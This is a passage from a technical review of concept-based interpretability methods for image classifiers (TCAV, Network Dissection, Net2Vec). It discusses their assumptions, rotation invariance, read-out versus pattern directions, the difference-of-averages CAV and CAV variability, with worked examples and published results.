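Only the people who had TCAV scores and knew what to look for rejected the flawed classifiers. Even they gave normal classifiers a median rating of only 3, one point above the flawed ones. TCAV therefore seems useful for checking a specific suspicion about something visible, but much less useful for finding a problem nobody has thought of.

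### Diabetic retinopathy

The 2018 paper's medical example is a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors base the grade on signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts and discussed the results with a medical expert.

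For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors associate with that grade and a low score to one that they don't. For grade 1, it gave a high score to microaneurysms, as expected, but also to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the expert said she would like to tell the network to put less emphasis on this type of aneurysm for grade 1.

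However, the score doesn't fully explain the mistake. A high score for grade 1 means that a step towards the sign raises the output for grade 1, which by itself would make the network *less* likely to choose grade 2. The sign causes the error only if it raises the output for grade 2 by more, so the sensitivities of both grades matter, including their sizes. Kim and colleagues also didn't report changing the network to see whether the errors went away. The example shows that TCAV can prompt a useful discussion with an expert, but not that it found the cause of the error.

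Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, repeated this test with a different network and six signs of disease. For each sign, they used 45 images that showed it and 45 that didn't, and balanced the other signs between the two groups to make the CAV less likely to reflect those signs too. They trained each CAV against 20 negative sets and tested it on 50 images per grade.

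Microaneurysms had the highest score for grade 1 and the growth of new blood vessels had the highest for grade 4, which agrees with the diagnostic guidelines. Abnormal small vessels within the retina had the highest score for grade 2, although doctors associate them mainly with grade 3. Storås and Sundgaard found these vessels in several of the grade 2 images, so the network may have learned a real pattern in its training labels. Cropping the concept images to the area around each sign made no significant difference, though the crop removed very little from many low-resolution images.

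Agreement with the guidelines in two different networks is encouraging, but even a fairly crude method should find broad agreement, because a network that grades retinas reasonably well has to respond to signs of disease somehow. The disagreements are more informative, and both studies needed further work to interpret them.

### One direction, any number of units

TCAV represents a concept as a single direction in activation space, which doesn't work for every concept. Suppose striped images have activations near (5, 0) or (0, 5) on two units, while images without stripes are near (0, 0) or (5, 5). No straight line separates the two groups, so no CAV can represent the concept well, although the two units together identify it perfectly. Wenkmann and Garreau describe later methods that replace the direction with a region of activation space or a curved boundary. In the original method, low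 accuracy on held-out images is the main sign that a single direction doesn't fit.

The assumption doesn't specify how many units the direction involves, and TCAV calculates the score the same way whether it involves one unit or all of them. Counting the non-zero weights wouldn't give the number of units either, because TCAV flattens the layer. A concept that depends on one unit can still have 196 non-zero weights in the GoogLeNet layer above, one for each position.

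Kim and colleagues compared CAVs with vectors from random images, but never with single units. The four zebra images show why a high TCAV score can't replace that comparison. If we use the first axis, (1, 0, 0), instead of the CAV, (0.6, 0.8, 0), the sensitivities are the first numbers in the gradients: 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. Three of the four are positive, so the first unit alone gets the same score, 0.75, as the CAV, which mixes two units. But the second image's sensitivity is positive only for the first unit, and the fourth's only for the CAV.

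## How do the three accounts differ in what they can detect?

Network Dissection, Net2Vec and TCAV all score activations with a linear model. *Concept Embedding Analysis* groups them together for this reason and distinguishes them by how they find the weights. Network Dissection picks a single unit, Net2Vec fits a logistic regression, and TCAV trains a support vector machine. They also need different labels and treat the activations differently:

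| | Network Dissection | Net2Vec, segmentation | Net2Vec, classification | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Outlined regions, or whole-image labels for textures and scenes | Outlined regions | One label per image | Example images with and without the concept |
| Activations | 1 or 0, cut at each unit's top 0.5% | 1 or 0, cut at each unit's top 0.5% | Raw, averaged over positions | Raw |
| Weights | None learned | One per unit | One per unit | One per unit and position |
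| Output | A concept label and an IoU for each unit | A mask for the concept and its IoU | The probability that an image contains the concept | The share of a class's images for which a step towards the concept raises the class output |
| Bears on | Sufficiency of one unit, and partly exclusivity | Sufficiency of one unit or several, and exclusivity | Sufficiency of one unit or several, and exclusivity | Use of a direction |

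Network Dissection calculates an IoU for every unit-concept pair, so its data could show whether a unit responds to several concepts, but its counts keep only each unit's best label. Zhou and colleagues also point out that this measure doesn't assess how well the whole layer can tell things apart. The accuracy of TCAV's linear classifier is relevant to this because it shows whether all the layer's units together are enough to distinguish a concept.

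Only TCAV measures effects on the network's output, so the other two methods can't show whether later layers use a unit that responds to stripes.

### What a rotation preserves

If a method gives the same result after we rotate a layer's axes, it can't show whether the original axes were special. So the rotation that Bau and colleagues used to test single units also lets us compare the three methods.

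Let **a** be the list of a layer's activations and Q a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ = I, the identity matrix. The rotated activations are **r** = Q**a**. Zhou and colleagues replace the rest of the network, h, with h′(**r**) = h(Qᵀ**r**), which first undoes the rotation. Every output stays the same, because h′(Q**a**) = h(QᵀQ**a**) = h(**a**).

The TCAV score then stays the same too, for three reasons.

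1. *The gradient rotates.* By the chain rule, ∇h′(**r**) = Q∇h(**a**).
2. *The CAV rotates.* A classifier with weights **w** gives the original activations the score **w** · **a**, plus an offset. With weights Q**w**, it gives the rotated activations the score (Q**w**) · (Q**a**) = **w** · **a**, plus the same offset. Each classifier for the original layer therefore has a twin for the rotated layer that makes identical predictions. If training chose **v** before, it will now choose Q**v**.
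3. *Their product doesn't change.* The sensitivity is (Q∇h) · (Q**v**) = ∇h · **v**, as before. Every image keeps its sign, so the score is the same, and so is the result of the significance test if it uses the same random images.

The second step requires that training doesn't favour some axes over others. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves that logistic regression meets this condition with an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so the twins have the same penalty. Ng adds that support vector machines also meet the condition, as does logistic regression without a penalty if it has a single best solution. In TCAV it usually won't have one, because a hyperplane can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, and the classifier can then keep improving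 its fit forever by making its weights larger. TCAV with logistic regression therefore needs the L2 penalty to meet the condition. The simpler CAV, which is the difference between the two groups' average activations, always rotates with the data.

An L1 penalty breaks the condition because it depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which rotation can change. The vector (1, 0) has a sum of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), whose sum is about 1.41. The same predictions now have a higher penalty, so training may choose a different vector. Rescaling each activation to the same variance before training also breaks the condition, because the scales depend on the axes.

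Net2Vec's classification model keeps its accuracy after the rotation if it uses all the filters. Rotating the activations before averaging over positions gives the same result as rotating the average. Each training step adds a weighted sum of activation vectors to the weights, so the steps rotate with the data. Accuracy therefore stays the same even if training stops early, as long as the starting weights don't favour any direction.

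A rotation changes Net2Vec's results for a subset of filters, because Net2Vec keeps the F filters with the largest weights. The rotation can turn a vector with one large weight into one with hundreds of small weights, and the ten filters with the largest weights may then contain little of the information.

Replacing the filters with mixtures of them can change Net2Vec's segmentation results even when it uses all the filters, because knowing which original filters passed their thresholds isn't enough to work out which mixtures would pass theirs. The change may well be small in that case, since Schwalbe found that removing the thresholds made no difference to test scores.

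Network Dissection never combines units, so rotating the representation should change its results the most. In the experiment by Bau and colleagues, the rotation removed 80% of the unique detectors.

Repeating Net2Vec's subset experiment on a rotated layer could therefore measure how special the units are. If a concept needed 10 of the original filters to reach a certain accuracy but 100 of the rotated ones, this would show that the original filters are much better than arbitrary directions, but that one of them isn't enough. Net2Vec's published experiments don't include this test.

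### A perfect detector rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose a layer has two units. One has an activation of 4 if the image contains stripes and 0 if it doesn't, and the other has an activation of 6 if the image contains grass and 0 if it doesn't. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees replaces the activations a and b with (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2:

| Image | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | (4, 0) | (2.8, 2.8) |
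| Stripes and grass | (4, 6) | (−1.4, 7.1) |
| Grass only | (0, 6) | (−4.2, 4.2) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first original unit detects stripes perfectly, but neither rotated unit does. For example, the second rotated unit responds more to grass alone (4.2) than to stripes alone (2.8). If the four kinds of image are equally common, the best cut-off for either rotated unit classifies 75% of images correctly. Together, though, the two rotated units still detect stripes perfectly, because their sum is about 5.7 for both kinds of striped image and 0 for the others.

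For a classifier like Net2Vec's, the accuracy with one unit falls from 100% to 75%, while the accuracy with both stays at 100%.

Network Dissection would find a much weaker stripe detector after the rotation, though one of these two units might still pass its low cut-off. If a rotation spread the stripe signal over hundreds of units, probably none would pass. Network Dissection would then report no stripe detector, even though a linear classifier could detect stripes from the layer's activations without error.

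For TCAV, suppose the zebra logit is 3a − b. The gradient is (3, −1) and the CAV is (1, 0), so the sensitivity is 3. After the rotation, the gradient is about (2.83, 1.41) and the CAV is about (0.71, 0.71), so the sensitivity is still 3. TCAV therefore gives the same result whether or not the network has a perfect stripe unit.

### The cost of a weight for every position

TCAV's result also stays the same under rotations that mix different positions. If we shuffled all 100,352 activations in the GoogLeNet layer from the previous section, in the same way for every image, the classifier would be just as accurate. It therefore doesn't use the fact that each unit contributes 196 of these activations, from different places in the image.

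Net2Vec's classification model does use this fact. It is equivalent to a TCAV classifier whose 196 weights for each unit must be equal, which leaves only 512 weights to learn. One can therefore take the derivative of a class's logit along a Net2Vec vector just as well as along a CAV, which makes the two methods easy to combine. Net2Vec's segmentation model also shares its weights across positions. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* describes this as an advantage over TCAV, since the model can make a separate prediction for each position.

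More weights generally require more training images. Ng proves that a method whose predictions stay the same when the input space is rotated needs, in the worst case, a number of examples at least proportional to the number of inputs, even if only one input determines the answer. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. Ng also ran a simulation with 100 examples and one relevant input. As the total number of inputs rose to 1,000, the error with an L2 penalty approached 50%, no better than guessing, while the error with an L1 penalty stayed low.

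TCAV often has a hundred times as many inputs as this simulation and only slightly more examples. In practice its classifiers do much better than the worst case, presumably because many activations carry similar information about a concept. For example, *Explaining Explainability* reports an accuracy above 96% for stripes in every ResNet-50 layer tested. But Ng's result suggests that a CAV is a poor tool for finding the one unit that matters, because it may put much of its weight on other units even when that one is sufficient.

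In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) measured how flattening affects the consistency of CAVs in three image classifiers and three object detectors. They trained some CAVs on flattened activations and others on each unit's average over positions. They repeated the training 15 times per concept, with 80 images of the concept each time, and calculated the average cosine between the resulting CAVs. Across the layers of ResNet-50, this average was 0.87 to 0.97 with averaging and 0.62 to 0.75 with flattening. The gap was largest in the earliest layer they tested in the detector SSD, where the cosine was 0.97 with averaging and 0.24 with flattening. They suggest that the flattened CAVs are less consistent because they have so many weights and so few training images.

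Flattening didn't always make the classifiers less accurate. In ResNet-50, the flattened CAVs separated the concepts slightly better in every layer. Two quite different vectors can therefore detect a concept about equally well, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the individual weights. Mikriukov and colleagues still recommend averaging as the default, and *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (2023) uses it because averaged CAVs are more stable, take less computation and don't depend on where the concept appears.

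They also tried the opposite, averaging over units and keeping one weight per position. These CAVs separated the concepts much less well, which they take as support for the view that the units and their combinations hold the information. This is probably right, but position was unlikely to help much with these test images. The concept images for the detectors were patches showing heads, torsos or legs, pasted onto random noise, so a head was no longer in its usual place at the top of a person.

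### Does a CAV depend on where the concept appears?

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues tested this in *Explaining Explainability*. They arranged the CAV's weights into a grid of positions and calculated the length of the weight vector at each one. Where the length is near zero, activations have almost no effect on the sensitivity. If the length is about the same everywhere, the CAV doesn't favour any part of the image.

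One experiment trained a small convolutional network on generated images of four coloured, textured shapes, which gave full control over position. CAVs were then made from images in which the concept appeared only on the left or only on the right. A second experiment used a ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, with either the middle or the edges of the concept images greyed out. In both experiments, the CAV's largest weights were roughly where the concept had been.

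When the concept could appear anywhere in the image, the average of 30 CAVs was nearly uniform across positions. But the individual CAVs for stripes in ResNet-50 were patchy, and each set of random contrast images produced different patches. Averaging many CAVs therefore evens out these differences, but a single CAV will favour some positions by chance.

Position also affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles on the left" in the artificial dataset, scores were high for the ordinary "striped" CAV and for the one made from stripes on the left. Scores for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from chance, which is correct because those stripes aren't evidence for the class. Without separate weights for each position, a vector could make this distinction only if some units already responded differently on the left and right.

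They are a problem if the concept images happen to favour one position and the user doesn't notice. Nicolson and colleagues give an example from a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Some photographs have dark borders, which might mislead the network. In the earlier layers, the CAV for "dark borders" had most of its weight along the top edge, so it represented borders elsewhere poorly. Flipping the concept images at random made the classifiers more accurate, but the weights became only slightly more even.

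### Which statements conflict?

Fong and Vedaldi conclude that most concepts require several filters, whereas Zhou and colleagues write that individual units match concepts better than linear combinations do. Both statements can be true because the two papers tested different combinations. Zhou and colleagues used the axes of a randomly rotated layer, while Fong and Vedaldi learned a combination for each concept. Single units can match concepts better than random combinations do even if each concept is spread over several units. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that one unit is enough for most concepts, which would contradict Net2Vec.

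Bau and colleagues expected concepts to be partly distributed, so Mikriukov and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that Network Dissection ignored the distributed nature of concept representations and that Net2Vec corrected this.

The papers are also consistent on whether a unit can detect more than one concept. Zhou and colleagues say that a unit might detect several, so we would expect the matches that Network Dissection leaves out to show what Fong and Vedaldi found, that some filters do.

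Researchers disagree about how much weight to give a unit's strongest activations. Fong and Vedaldi argue that focusing on them favours cases that are easy to interpret but not typical of how the unit behaves. This is a fair criticism of Network Dissection, whose labels depend entirely on the top 0.5% of activations. It also applies to Net2Vec's own segmentation results, which use the same cut-off, but not to its classification results.

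The accounts conflict most clearly where Kim and colleagues describe the earlier work. They cite both Szegedy's experiment and Network Dissection as evidence that combinations of units can carry meaningful information, and say that Network Dissection showed that simple linear classifiers can learn meaningful directions. But Network Dissection labels units without training a classifier, and the combinations in its rotation test matched far fewer concepts than the units did. The two cited papers also reached opposite conclusions about whether single units are better than random directions. These discrepancies don't undermine TCAV, which works the same way however many units the direction involves.

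## Does a learned concept vector point at the concept?

Net2Vec and TCAV both learn weights that detect a concept, and TCAV uses those weights as the concept's direction. But the weights that best detect stripes can point in a different direction from the change in a layer's activations when stripes appear in an image. TCAV needs the direction of that change, because its score is meant to measure how a little more of the concept would affect the output.

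Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained this problem for recordings of brain activity, where researchers often took a large weight as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. Their simplest example also works for a network's units. Let s be the concept and d a distractor, something unrelated that also affects the activations:

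unit 1 = s + d

unit 2 = d

For example, s could be 1 if the image has stripes and 0 if it doesn't, and d could be the image's brightness on a scale from 0 to 10. If unit 1 has an activation of 6, the image might have stripes and a brightness of 5, or no stripes and a brightness of 6. Subtracting unit 2 removes the brightness and leaves exactly s, so the best weights are (1, −1). But adding stripes to an image raises unit 1 and leaves unit 2 unchanged, so the concept moves the activations along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the direction of the weights.

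Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) a filter and (1, 0) a pattern. Since "filter" also means a unit, *read-out direction* and *pattern direction* are clearer names.

### Large weights on units that ignore the concept

In this example, unit 2 has as large a weight as unit 1, although it doesn't respond to stripes. In another, more extreme example by Haufe and colleagues, two groups of measurements differ only in the first of two channels, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label, the second 0.04, and the weighted sum 0.92.

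Net2Vec chooses its subsets of filters by absolute weight. If these two channels were filters and Net2Vec could keep only one, it would keep the useless one. This might help explain why one AlexNet filter had the largest weight for more than a hundred concepts but was no better than chance at recognizing elephants. A filter that mainly cancels something common to many photographs would behave this way, but so would a filter with small activations.

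The number of units a linear detector needs can differ from the number that change when the concept appears. In the example, a linear detector of stripes needs both units, but only one of them changes when stripes appear, so it would be misleading to say that stripes are spread over two units. If unit 1 is instead s and unit 2 is s + d, stripes change both units, but the best weights are (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues therefore warn that a classifier with few non-zero weights doesn't show that few channels carry the signal.

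Net2Vec's curves are still a fair measure of how many filters its linear detectors need. They are weaker evidence of how many filters respond to the concept, because a detector may use some filters only to cancel out others.

How much this matters depends on how much variation unrelated to the concept the units share. Suppose each unit in the first example also has random variation of its own. If its variance equals the distractor's, the best weights are (1, −0.5), and if it is nine times as large, they are (1, −0.1). Unit 2 therefore gets a large weight only if the distractor dominates the units' own variation. Units in the same layer surely share some variation, since they respond to the same image, but the amount has to be measured in each case.

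### How TCAV can get the wrong answer

Suppose the output for a class is minus unit 2, so that brightness lowers it and stripes have no effect. The gradient is (0, −1), and the read-out direction for stripes, scaled to length one, is about (0.71, −0.71). The derivative along that direction is about 0.71 for every image, so the TCAV score for stripes is 1, the highest possible, even though stripes don't affect the output.

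TCAV can also miss a real effect. If the output is the sum of units 1 and 2, its derivative along the read-out direction is zero, even though adding stripes raises the output by 1.

Repeating the training with different random images wouldn't reveal either error, because the weight on unit 2 isn't due to chance. Haufe and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 64 channels. Their classifiers gave large weights to a group of channels that contained only the distractor, and these weights were consistent enough across 100 datasets that they would have been statistically significant.

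### Subtracting the averages

Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a read-out direction into a pattern direction. For each unit, one calculates the covariance between its activation and the classifier's score, then divides by the variance of the score:

pattern = Σw / variance of the score

Here w is the weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the stripes example, the score is unit 1 minus unit 2, which equals s. If brightness is unrelated to stripes, unit 2 has no covariance with s, and the formula gives (1, 0).

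When every example is labelled as having the concept or not, an even simpler method is to subtract the average activations of the images without the concept from the average activations of those with it. If the average brightness is 5 in both groups, the averages are (6, 5) with the concept and (5, 5) without it, and their difference is again (1, 0).

In the simulation, the signal made up 10% of the data and the distractor 60%. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, and adding an L2 penalty raised this to 0.76. The converted patterns and the covariance between each channel and the label both reached 0.96 to 0.99. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that, for labels with two values, this covariance is proportional to the difference of averages.

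Researchers have proposed this vector for TCAV under three names. Martin's dissertation, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), calls it the difference of means and recommends it because a support vector machine can depend heavily on a few unusual images. Pahde and colleagues call it the pattern-CAV and chose it because it is less affected by distractors. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) wanted a faster method, and their *FastCAV* runs from the average of all the images to the average of the concept images. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that this vector is the pattern-CAV multiplied by the share of images that lack the concept. The two differ only in length, so they give the same TCAV score.

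The read-out and pattern directions coincide if, among images with the same label, the units vary independently and by the same amount. This is one of the conditions under which Schmalwasser and colleagues show that their vector matches Fisher's discriminant, an established linear classifier. If the units vary independently but by different amounts, the two vectors' entries have the same signs and zeros, but the vectors aren't parallel. For example, multiplying one unit's activations by 1,000 also multiplies the concept's effect on that unit by 1,000, but divides the unit's read-out weight by 1,000.

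The TCAV score can mislead even when the concept direction is correct. When the output is minus unit 2, the derivative along (1, 0) is exactly zero. As *α-TCAV* points out, the score counts zero as negative, so it would be 0, which normally means that the concept lowers the output. A slight error in the direction could just as easily make the score 1.

### Tests with a known direction

To test the two kinds of vector on real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed to know how a concept changes the activations. They added a timestamp to some photographs in a skin-cancer collection and brightened some X-rays of children's hands. They also generated pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a particular wing or beak. They could then run versions of the same image with and without the concept through a network and subtract one set of activations from the other.

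In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's weights were. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Putting the units on a common scale before training brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the difference of averages was still closer.

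This test somewhat favours the difference of averages, because the true direction is also a difference between activations with and without the concept. But that difference seems the right standard for TCAV, whose score is supposed to describe the effect of adding a concept.

They then calculated TCAV scores for the birds, where each class depends on one part by design. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of averages gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the weights of linear classifiers gave less extreme scores. In ResNet-18, every method gave scores that far from 0.5. However, 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so a vector that consistently pointed the wrong way would do just as well on this measure.

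A more practical test was whether the vectors could help repair a network that relied on an irrelevant signal. Pahde and colleagues retrained each network with a penalty on the square of the derivative along the signal's vector, and then tested it on images that all contained the signal:

| Network and signal | Accuracy before the repair | Repaired with the support vector machine's weights | Repaired with the difference of averages |
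|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55% | 54% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |

The difference of averages did better in three of the four cases. But for ResNet-18 with timestamps, it lowered accuracy on images *without* the signal from 84% to 76%, while the support vector machine's weights lowered it only to 82%, so the penalty may also have removed something useful. The repair worked better in VGG-16, where the difference of averages reduced the share of the output attributed to the timestamp's pixels from 62% to 26%, while the support vector machine's weights reduced it only to 55%.

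Even with a better vector, using CAVs may not be the best way to repair a network. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several methods on small datasets with strong misleading signals. The most consistent method adds edited images to the training data instead of using CAVs.

### Does the choice of method matter in practice?

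The best evidence in defence of ordinary CAVs comes from Schmalwasser and colleagues. They used 60 images per concept from Broden and 60 random images to compare vectors from a support vector machine with vectors from the difference of averages in seven networks. The average cosine between the two vectors ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, and TCAV results were usually similar. In Inception V3, for example, the TCAV score of stripes for the class "lionfish" was 0.73 with the support vector machine and 0.78 with the difference of averages.

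The difference of averages was also slightly more accurate at detecting concepts in six of the seven networks, whereas Pahde and colleagues found that classifiers were better at detection. The number of images probably explains the discrepancy. The layers that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested had between about 140,000 and 900,000 activations on average, so 120 images are far too few to learn which activations cancel which distractors. Relatedly, Schnoor and colleagues prove that the weights of ridge regression, a linear method with an L2 penalty, approach the difference of averages as the penalty grows.

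In TCAV's usual setting, the classifier may not have enough data to make the mistake in the stripes example. The mistake should be more likely with more images or fewer weights, as when a method averages each unit over positions. That averaging also makes CAVs more stable, so the most consistent CAVs don't necessarily point in the right direction.

Even a cosine of 0.84, the average for ResNet-50, means an angle of about 33 degrees between the two directions. The sensitivity along the read-out direction is 0.84 times the sensitivity along the difference of averages, plus 0.54 times the sensitivity along a direction perpendicular to it. This second term will rarely change the sign for a concept with a strong effect, but it can determine the score for a concept with little or no effect. The two methods should therefore agree on dots for ladybugs, as they did, and disagree mainly about concepts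 with weaker effects.

Pahde and colleagues recommend the classifier's weights when the goal is only to detect a concept. Their criticism therefore applies to Net2Vec when researchers use its weights to infer what individual filters represent, but not when they use its detectors to find a concept in an image.

### Concepts that occur together

The difference of averages points at the concept only if everything else is equally common in both groups of images. Suppose unit 1 has an activation of 1 when an image shows stripes and 0 otherwise, and unit 2 does the same for grass. If 90% of the striped images show grass but only 30% of the others do, the averages are (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.3), and the difference is (1, 0.6). TCAV would then count stripes as important to an output that depends only on grass.

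A linear classifier could avoid this error, because unit 1 detects stripes perfectly and the best weights are (1, 0). So the difference of averages isn't always better than a classifier. It works well when distractors are unrelated to the concept, but badly when they accompany it.

If the grass is labelled too, regressing each unit's activation on both labels can separate the effect of stripes from that of grass, unless the two always occur together. If they do, or if the grass isn't labelled, the remedy is to choose better images, as Storås and Sundgaard did by balancing the other signs of eye disease between their two groups.

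*Explaining Explainability* describes three properties that can make CAVs harder to interpret. One is entanglement, in which a CAV partly represents other concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues may have found a case. In GoogLeNet's later layers, "striped" mattered more for ladybugs than "zigzagged" did, they suspect because many of the photographs showed blades of grass. The support vector machine gave the same result, so agreement between the two methods doesn't rule out this kind of confusion.

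Correlations between concepts can even reverse the sign of an entry in the vector. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which uses the conversion by Haufe and colleagues, keeps only the size of each entry because correlations between sources, among other things, can affect its sign. TCAV can't discard signs, because its score is a count of signs.

An overlap between two CAVs may come from the network itself, which would answer part of this criticism. If the network represents stripes and grass along overlapping directions, a step towards stripes resembles a small step towards grass, and the later layers will respond accordingly. *Explaining Explainability* similarly describes entanglement as both an opportunity and a challenge. But the overlap looks the same whether it comes from the network or from the photographs. Haufe and colleagues say that analysing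 brain recordings can't distinguish correlations within the brain from those that the experiment created. For an image network, researchers can at least make new images in which the two concepts vary independently.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by cutting the concept out of its surroundings. A segmentation program finds the region that shows, say, a yellow beak, and the network processes only that region. The CAV is the average activation for such regions minus the average for regions that show other concepts. This should keep grass and sky out of the vector. But every yellow beak is also a beak, so the vector will represent beaks in general unless the other regions include beaks of different colours.

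### The examples define the concept

The same word can also lead to different vectors, depending on the images chosen to represent it. Martin tested two sets of textures on zebras in a late layer of Inception V3. One set, called "striped", showed mostly organic stripes, such as those on animals. The other, called "banded", showed a different kind of stripe. In one run, 146 of 150 zebra images had a positive sensitivity to "striped", whereas the TCAV score for "banded" was 0. Someone who chose the banded textures might conclude that stripes make the network less likely to predict "zebra".

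However, scores for "striped" varied widely between runs in that layer, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Martin also found that the banded CAV sorted zebra photographs very well by how closely they matched the concept. The vector could therefore represent a real visual property even though its TCAV score was 0.

The images without the concept matter just as much. If their average shifts, the difference of averages shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. For example, if someone compares blue photographs with random noise, the vector will include everything that distinguishes photographs from noise, as well as the colour blue.

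To test the worst case, Schnoor and colleagues used optimisation to alter a CAV in ResNet-18 so that the sensitivities for chosen classes had the wrong sign as often as possible, which pushed the TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. But they did this in activation space, and didn't show that anyone could find a set of ordinary photographs with the same effect.

Kim and colleagues deliberately use the dependence on contrast images in relative CAVs. This dependence is reasonable when the comparison is explicit, but less so when a score is described simply as the importance of stripes, because the score depends on what the stripes were compared with. The problem differs from sampling error, since a larger sample of unsuitable contrast images would only make the estimate more precise without correcting the comparison.

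### Different layers, different answers

*Explaining Explainability* also warns that a concept's CAVs may be inconsistent between layers. Using the difference of averages, Martin found an average TCAV score for stripes and zebras of 0.87 in a middle layer of Inception V3, but only 0.56 in a later one. Some concepts also become easier or harder to detect from layer to layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues ranked textures by how early in training, and how accurately, a CAV could detect them in ResNet-50. "Wave" ranked first in the earliest of four blocks of layers and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

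TCAV scores can disagree between layers because the effect of an earlier layer on a later one depends on the image. Let **v** be a CAV in the earlier layer and J the matrix of derivatives of the later layer's activations with respect to the earlier layer's. A small step along **v** moves the later activations along J**v**, so by the chain rule, the sensitivity to **v** in the earlier layer equals the sensitivity to J**v** in the later one. If the later CAV pointed along J**v** for every image, the two layers would have the same TCAV score. But J usually differs between images because different images activate different units, so one fixed CAV generally can't match J**v** for all of them.

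A single ReLU can make the TCAV scores from two layers disagree. Suppose an earlier unit has activation a, a later unit has activation ReLU(a − 4), and the output equals the later unit. Images with stripes have a = 6 and images without have a = 1, so the CAV points towards higher activation in both layers. For a class whose images have a = 3, a small step in the earlier layer doesn't reach the threshold of 4, so the sensitivity is zero and the TCAV score is 0. In the later layer, a small step raises the output directly, so the score is 1.

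Both CAVs point the right way, but their scores differ because a tiny step in the earlier layer isn't equivalent to a tiny step in the later one. Adding enough stripes to raise a from 3 to 6 would increase the output by 2, which the earlier layer's score doesn't reflect. A disagreement between layers therefore doesn't prove an error, but it makes a score from one layer a poor summary of the whole network.

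### When no single direction will do

All of these methods assume that adding a concept moves the activations in roughly the same direction in every image. This assumption fails in the earlier example, where striped images lie near (5, 0) or (0, 5) and other images lie near (0, 0) or (5, 5). Both groups average (2.5, 2.5), so the difference between the averages is zero. In practice, the sample averages would differ slightly by chance, which would produce a small vector. Once scaled to length one, it would look like any other CAV, apart from its low accuracy.

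Less extreme cases may be harder to notice. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* suggests that distant cars activate different units from nearby ones. If so, the difference of averages points somewhere between the directions for the two groups. It can detect both kinds of car fairly well without matching the change in activations that adding either kind would cause.

In 2022, Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions. *α-TCAV* explains that these represent a concept as a region of activation space instead of a single vector. A region can include both groups of striped images in the example, but no single direction leads to it from every point. From (0, 0), raising either unit leads towards stripes, while getting there from (5, 5) requires lowering one. A test based on regions therefore has to measure a concept's influence another way, or use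 a different direction for each image.

More flexible boundaries also make it easier to find concepts that the network doesn't represent in any useful form. A curved boundary trained on few examples may fit accidental differences between the two sets of images. Even with many examples, it may compute something the network doesn't, such as a combination of two units that no later layer uses. Pahde and colleagues still assume a single direction but try to estimate it better. This is sensible when a linear classifier already detects the concept well on new images, though even then several different directions may be involved.

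## Would another sample of images give the same TCAV result?

Two people who test stripes on the same zebra images in the same layer will usually get different CAVs, because they draw different random images for contrast and may choose different pictures of stripes. A CAV is therefore a random vector, and the TCAV score computed from it is random too. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run, suggesting that the concept matters, and 0.5 in the next, suggesting that it doesn't.

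### How quickly a CAV settles

They measure a CAV's variability by its total variance, the sum of the variances of its coordinates. They keep the concept images fixed and vary only the number of random images, N, because random images are much easier to get.

When the CAV is a difference of averages, using ten times as many random images cuts its total variance to a tenth, because the variance of an average of N independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by N. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance also falls as 1/N for support vector machines and for logistic regression with an L2 penalty, once N is large. Their proof for logistic regression establishes only the rate of convergence, because it assumes that the CAV approaches some fixed vector as N grows.

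They then computed 50 CAVs at each of several values of N from 10 to 300, using a new random sample for each CAV, and repeated this ten times. They fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the total variance. If the variance fell exactly as 1/N, b would be zero and the variance would shrink 30-fold over this range. For three textures in a middle layer of ResNet-50, the fitted curves give:

| Method | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 | Reduction |
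|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.126 | 7-fold |
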